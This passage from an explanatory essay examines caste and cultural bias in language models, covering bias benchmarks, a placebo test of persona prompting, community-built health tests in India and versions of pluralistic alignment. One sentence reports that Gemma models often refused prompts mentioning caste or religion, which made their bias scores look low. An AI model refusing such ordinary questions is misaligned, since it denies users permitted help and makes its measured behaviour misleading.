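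The paper's explanation also needs adjusting. The authors blame the way models generate text by likelihood, but they left the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable options, at the default of 1. At that setting a model picks options roughly in proportion to their learned probabilities, so any sharpening must already have been in those probabilities, and tuning is a likely cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which training on people's preferences between answers made a model's output less varied, while an earlier stage of tuning did not. One reason, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), is that people tend to prefer the more typical of two equally correct answers. It also cautions that narrowing is not inevitable, and that some models' output is more varied than the data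 it should match.

I think the audit establishes a large bias in one model's default stories and makes amplification plausible for religion. It doesn't show that LLMs in general are winner-take-all. It covers only English prompts, and the five authors who grew up in India disclose that they all belong to the General category.

### Caste bias in newer models

Most of the later tests here measure stereotypes, and none repeats the story count, so they can't show whether newer models still leave out Dalits and Muslims to the same degree. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues asked 11 models questions about two people, such as which one is a criminal, without giving enough information to answer, so the correct answer was "unknown". Some questions stated each person's caste, and others only hinted at it, for instance by mentioning that one person wears a *janeu*, the sacred thread associated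 with Brahmins.

The bias score is the share of questions on which the model guesses, multiplied by how far its guesses lean towards the stereotype. For example, suppose a model guesses on 80 of 100 questions and 70 of those guesses fit the stereotype. The lean is 2 × 70/80 − 1 = 0.75, and the score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A score of zero means no lean in either direction.

| Caste bias score | Caste named | Caste hinted at |
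|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open-weight models | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The open-weight models, which anyone can download, were more biased on caste than on age, gender, religion, region or wealth. Showing them five worked examples reduced their average bias across the six categories by 84%, but caste bias was still 0.19, more than four times as high as bias in any other category. Caste bias almost vanished when the text did contain the answer, so these models seem to rely on stereotypes mainly when they lack information.

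The three commercial models did much better, though each answered only 600 questions, spread across all the categories. GPT-5-mini reversed the usual pattern, showing more bias when the question named the caste.

A low bias score can also mean that a model avoids the subject. In *IndiCASA* (2025), a test of small open models, Google's Gemma 3 1B had the lowest overall bias score, but the researchers noticed that Gemma models often refused to answer prompts that mentioned caste or religion.

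*AMBEDKAR* (2025) provides the evidence closest to the story audit. When filling in blanks, DeepSeek V3 favoured dominant castes such as Brahmins and Banias and underrepresented Dalit castes such as the Valmikis and Chamars. This makes the skew less likely to be specific to GPT-4 Turbo.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* describes a small audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude. It gives examples but no counts, so it can't show how common the bias is. Asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, all three models chose surnames associated with dominant castes. Grok suggested the name "Ramesh Valmiki" for someone doing manual scavenging, the illegal but persistent practice of cleaning up human waste by hand. Gemini polished an email in which a man introduced himself as "a Dalit researcher" and left out the word "Dalit".

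## What a culturally aware model would need

The easiest way to address cultural bias is to tell the model what kind of person to answer as. This is called socio-demographic prompting. It needs no new data or training, only a line such as "You are a person from Morocco", and researchers use it both to look for bias and to correct it. A study Bali co-authored suggests that, in many models, much of the effect of such a line is unrelated to the country it names.

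### A placebo for prompts

Drug trials give some patients a placebo because people often get better for reasons unrelated to the drug. In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) applied the same logic to prompts. If a model's answers change as much when the prompt mentions a house number as when it mentions a person's country, the model may be reacting to any extra words rather than using cultural knowledge.

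Suppose a team asks a model whether guests may keep their shoes on indoors, using five wordings of the prompt for each country. The model answers "acceptable" 0 times out of 5 for Japan, 1 for Morocco and 5 for Argentina. The average is 2, and the variance (the average squared distance from it) is (4 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. When the team replaces the countries with house numbers 8, 44 and 191, the counts are 5, 0 and 1. The variance is again about 4.7, so the gap between Japan and Argentina is poor evidence that the model has learned anything about Japanese homes. If the count had been 2 for every house number, the variance would have been zero and the gap would have been better evidence.

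The real study used nine kinds of cue, with 30 cues of each kind and five wordings.

| Kind of cue | Examples | Role in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Country of residence | Japan, Morocco | Cultural |
| Personal name | Hiroshi, Youssef | Cultural |
| Food | Sushi, tagine | Cultural |
| Word for a relative | *Ehefrau*, *mujer* | Cultural |
| Disease | Lyme disease, bronchitis | Placebo |
| Hobby | Jogging, magic tricks | Placebo |
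| Favourite programming language | Ruby, Fortran | Placebo |
| Favourite planet | Saturn | Placebo |
| House number | 8, 191 | Placebo |

The team added these cues to 50 questions from each of four datasets. The culturally sensitive datasets were EtiCor, about etiquette in different regions, and CALI, about what Indian and American readers infer from a sentence. The supposedly neutral ones were science questions from the exam collection MMLU and everyday moral judgements from ETHICS. Each model gave 270,000 answers.

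The answers of Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied about as much with the placebos as with the cultural cues. On the science questions, where a person's background should make no difference, Llama changed as many as 15 of its 50 answers. Mentioning India changed 7 and mentioning biryani changed 14. Llama was also asked, in effect, whether it is all right to pick a neighbour's prize roses. It assessed the sentence's grammar for a learner of the programming language Groovy and answered "acceptable", but judged the act morally for a learner of Java and answered "non-acceptable".

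GPT-4 was the exception because its answers varied least overall and, except on ETHICS, mostly where the team expected. The ETHICS questions on which it varied most were dilemmas that different cultures might well resolve differently, so the dataset may be partly at fault.

The variance measures how much the answers moved, not whether they moved in the right direction. A model could contain a fair amount of information about Moroccan etiquette and still give different answers when a house number changes. Some cues also look wrong. The name for Germany was Chiara, which is Italian, and the word for a Japanese relative was *qi*, which is Chinese for "wife". Such errors would make the answers to one country's cues agree less with one another, and the team took low agreement as a sign of erratic models. But the errors can't explain why programming languages had such a large effect on Llama.

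The preprint concluded that most LLMs were not ready for culture-specific applications built by prompting alone. In the published abstract, Mukherjee and colleagues limit their doubts to models that are unstable when given arbitrary cues. Their results support only this narrower claim.

### Whom such prompts help

GPT-4's better results suggest that stronger models might solve the problem, but later work only partly supports this. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) tested GPT-4o and Claude with demographic details and with irrelevant details as a placebo. The demographic details changed the answers more systematically, but some of the placebo shifts were larger.

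*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) found that these prompts could improve results, but that the effect depended heavily on the phrasing and the model. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common types of prompt. A researcher can tell the model that it is a Hispanic woman, ask it to think of one, stage an interview with one, or just mention a "Ms. Garcia". Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested nine models and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*.

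The average effect can also hide opposite effects on different groups. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate how offensive, polite or intimate short English texts were, and compared the ratings with those of 971 people. Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White, college-educated people. Adding a profile made little difference on average to tuned models, but it moved their ratings closer to those of White people and men and further from those of Black people, Asian people and women.

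The table shows the results for offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. A faithful profile would give the same number in both columns.

| Profile | How far the group's ratings differ from the average | How far the profile moved tuned models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |

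Women found the comments about as offensive as everyone else did, but models told to answer as a woman rated them more offensive. When told to answer as a Black person, the models adjusted their ratings in the right direction but overshot by about half. This reduced accuracy for Black raters as much as shifting 30% of the model's answers one step the wrong way on a five-point scale would. Untuned models improved for every group, so tuning is a likely source of the problem. Occhipinti and colleagues did not test caste, but a prompt to answer as a Dalit could easily go wrong in the same way.

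The evidence is somewhat better for national cultures. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected the views of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Naming the culture brought models closer to these people's values, but it made the simulated population less varied than the real one and gave some subgroups too much weight.

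Pandey, Saha and Choudhury (2025), in *To Generate or Discriminate?*, warn against blaming every poor result on bias, because answering as someone else is hard in itself. They reversed the task by showing models what readers had found difficult in English book reviews and asking whether the readers were from India, Mexico or the United States. The models did better with real readers' difficulties than with simulated ones, but this advantage nearly disappeared when the models had to judge individual readers. A country label may therefore be useful for describing a group but of little use for understanding an individual user.

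### Asking before building

Bali's projects start with people who might use the technology. She told Microsoft Research that she and her former colleague Monojit Choudhury work in four steps: discover, design, develop and deploy. Discovery comes first because researchers tend to arrive with their own ideas of what a community needs. When her team talked to the small community of Idu Mishmi speakers in north-east India, the researchers had translation and speech recognition in mind, but the speakers wanted a dictionary on their phones.

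Her example for the design step is the common Indian practice of verifying users by phone number. Many women don't have a mobile phone, and others may not feel safe giving out their number, so an app that requires one can exclude them. The team then develops and deploys at the same time, releasing something quickly, letting it fail and improving it. The same approach led to Shiksha, a tool for teachers. Interviews with more than a hundred teachers showed that lesson plans were a big problem for them, and Bali says the tool now produces one in under seven minutes.

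This process is good for finding out what to build, which a benchmark can't do. It is less clear how the process would fix a general-purpose model with a billion users, since a dictionary doesn't change the model. Communities also disagree among themselves. *Aligning AI with Culture*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that local models can start arguments over who should govern them and what they should leave out.

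### A Kerala "Frozen"

Kahani (Hindi for "story") began when Bali's colleague Sameer Segal tried to make up stories for his daughter with generative AI. Bali's example is a version of *Frozen* set in Kerala. The pictures had the beaches and the coconut trees, but also a blond princess in a gown. The text was much less of a problem, and the model did "a fantastic job" when asked for an Indian Little Red Riding Hood. The image model also failed to recognise a *nazar battu*, a mask that people hang on a new house to ward off the evil eye. Bali said the team was trying to give the system reference images.

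The version in *Kahani* (Hamna, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2024), which Bali co-wrote, relies on prompting instead. GPT-4 Turbo picks out cultural clues in the user's request, such as a place or a name, and expands on them. It then writes the story, describes each character, plans four scenes and writes a prompt for the image model Stable Diffusion XL. It also replaces local words with descriptions of what the things look like, because the image model doesn't know the words.

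Eighteen Indian parents and teachers each compared two pairs of stories without knowing which tool had made them. Kahani did at least as well as ChatGPT with DALL-E 3 in 27 of the 36 comparisons. The two tools' ratings differed significantly on cultural nuance and the accuracy of cultural details, but not on plot.

The comparison was not quite fair, because the team gave ChatGPT extra instructions about length, reading level and the number of pictures, but none about culture. The result therefore shows that asking for local detail step by step works better than not asking, but it does not show how ChatGPT would have done with the same help. It is still encouraging after the placebo study. Kahani's approach may work better because it specifies clothes, food and streets, while a socio-demographic prompt supplies only an identity. Kahani also runs on a version of GPT-4, the one model that had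 handled irrelevant cues reasonably well.

Adding detail also introduced errors, such as a picture of a 5,000-rupee note, which doesn't exist. The sample image prompt in the paper still asks for "Pixar style". Parents also wanted more girls and outdoor games, and one asked why the schoolboys were always playing cricket.

### Health questions from the people who ask them

Bali is also a co-author of Samiksha, a method for building tests with the people a chatbot is meant to serve. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, tried it on health advice in India:

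1. They interviewed five health organisations about what people ask and what a good answer looks like.
2. Fifteen paid workers wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, drawing on their own lives.
3. Twenty-three native speakers rated the answers of three models for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and recorded voice notes explaining their ratings. They also chose between pairs of answers.

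A translated medical exam would contain few questions like these. One person asked whether wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children. Another said that the older women at home wanted a baby breastfed straight after birth, but the hospital's doctors prevented it. The older women's view is closer to the World Health Organization's recommendation, which is to start breastfeeding within an hour of birth.

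The raters preferred Qwen3, a Chinese model, to the Indian-built Sarvam-M, and ranked Llama 3.1 last. GPT-4o, which the team tested as an automatic judge, rated Sarvam-M highest. The two automatic judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some of that gap could come from noise in the human ratings and from the judges giving nearly everything top marks. Even so, a developer who used GPT-4o to decide which answers suit Indian users would have chosen Sarvam-M over the model the raters preferred.

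The community members who wrote the questions were aged 19 to 36, all of them used chatbots regularly, and all but one had studied beyond high school. The women in Kannauj who struggled with GPT's sentences about cowboys would probably have asked different questions. The organisations had also said that answers should take account of a user's family instead of treating everyone as an individual. None of the four rating criteria covers this, so cultural fit affected the scores only if a rater happened to think of it.

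### Three kinds of pluralism

Bali said in New Delhi that models should be "adaptive to the full range of global norms", according to Outlook Business. That could mean several things. Pluralistic alignment means designing a model to serve people with differing values instead of one averaged set, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three versions of it. Suppose an Indian user asks whether to marry someone from another caste.

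**Overton pluralism** means giving the whole range of reasonable answers, with the main reasons behind them. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society considers acceptable. Somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues include any answer with which "significant swaths of the population would agree". Opposition to the marriage would qualify on that definition, unless the developer ruled it out. The skill seems teachable, since *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained even a small model to give a range of views.

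**Steerable pluralism** means answering from a particular perspective on request, such as that of a Dalit activist or a Brahmin grandmother. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats cultural alignment as a form of steerable pluralism. Given a description of a group of people, the model must answer as they would, and the placebo study and the offensiveness ratings both show models failing to do so. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes.

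**Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70% of that population opposed such marriages, 70% of the model's answers would be against them too. The story audit used this kind of standard when it compared the castes in GPT-4 Turbo's stories with the census. A developer would have to choose the population, such as India, Kerala or Kerala's Muslims, and find out what its members think. Opinion surveys may not be enough, because Yao and colleagues found that people's answers to abstract questionnaires only weakly predicted which values they put first in concrete situations.

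No single version suits every task. Matching the population makes sense for a thousand stories about weddings, where the absence of Muslims is plainly a distortion. For advice, a range of answers is more useful, because matching the population would give each user one view at random. Steering suits a tool like Kahani, whose users have already said where the story takes place.

### Universal tests and local hierarchies

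Samiksha shows how the universal protocols Bali wants might work in practice, because another country could follow the same three steps with its own organisations, questions and raters. But scores from different countries would not be directly comparable. If a model gets 80% in Karnataka and 70% in Kenya, the questions may have been harder or the raters stricter in Kenya. A company that wants to know where its product is failing would also need some shared questions, which someone would have to choose.

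The harder problem is that a culture's norms include its hierarchies. If alignment means only resembling users, a perfectly aligned model would be casteist wherever its users are casteist. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model matching a population will repeat common opinions even when they are harmful. In Rajasthan, for example, marriages between the broad caste groups are so rare that a model that reproduced the state's marriage patterns would almost never write about one.

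Bali's position doesn't commit her to this, since she wants developers to treat caste as a harm to guard against. But doing so means taking a side, and developers need a justification other than "this is what people there think". They can find one within India, where the constitution abolished untouchability and Dalits have fought caste for generations. Developers who build a model that won't rank people by caste are therefore siding with some Indians against others, not imposing a Western norm, and a survey can't settle whether they should.

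The Kahani study suggests that users may want more than an accurate picture of their culture. Parents asked for stories that reflected the values they hoped to pass on as well as the India they already knew, with girls in more active roles. A developer can build a model that portrays a culture accurately and still lets users ask for stories like these.

### Can a test capture culture at all?

Some social scientists think the whole benchmarking approach is mistaken. In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) argue that it reduces culture to facts and demographic categories and treats resemblance to a list as understanding. They borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, but only the wink means something, and understanding it requires knowing the situation. They see cultural alignment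 as a property of a particular exchange between a user and a model, so a model could score well on a cultural quiz and still misunderstand a user. They call for ethnographic methods, such as studying how people use AI in real settings, alongside feedback from varied groups of users.

Community-led data collection meets part of this need. DOSA's artifacts came from people describing their own culture to one another. Samiksha has no list of correct answers because, as Hamna and colleagues explain, fixed answers would risk "flattening this variability". Unlike a multiple-choice test, it also uses voice notes to record why a rater disliked an answer.

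But Samiksha still turns those judgements into "yes", "somewhat" or "no", and it tests one question and one answer at a time. The health organisations had told the team that a good reply begins by asking for missing details, because people often leave them out. In a single-turn test, a model cannot gain credit for asking, and may lose marks for not answering.

Ethnography would catch this, but developers release new models faster than anyone could study their use in even a few of India's languages. Orlowski and colleagues also don't report trying their approach on a model. A benchmark can at least show within days that a new version has got worse in Malayalam. It makes sense to use fieldwork to choose the test questions and check whether the scores match people's experience, and to repeat the fieldwork when they don't.
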